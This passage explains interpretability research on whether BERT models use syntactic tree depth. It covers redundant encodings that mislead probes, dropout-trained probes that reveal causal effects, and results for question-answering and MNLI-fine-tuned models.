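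Probes for a word's depth in the tree produced no consistent change, and neither did any probe on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues first took the second result to mean that the question-answering model may not use syntax. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) overturned that reading. If a vector holds the same information twice, the probe may rely on one copy and the model on the other, in which case changing the probe's copy does not affect the model's predictions.

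BERT seems to hold duplicate copies of some syntactic information. At layer 4 of BERT-base, the first half of a word's vector carries an estimated 2.2 nats of information about the word's depth in the syntax tree (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the second half carries 2.6. The whole vector carries only 2.7, so most of the information is in both halves.

The follow-up therefore trained probes with random parts of the vector switched off, which forces a probe to use every copy of the information. With these probes, changes to depth also altered BERT's predictions. Given "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", the question-answering model also became more or less likely to include the men in its answer, depending on the tree. Giving that model the correct tree at layer 4 usually improved its answers to questions that depend on agreement.

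Two models fine-tuned on MNLI, one with extra examples that penalise shortcuts, still showed no effect. Both predicted that the second sentence followed from the first for every ambiguous example, whichever tree they received. They may not use syntax for this task, or may use it in a form that even the new probes do not detect.
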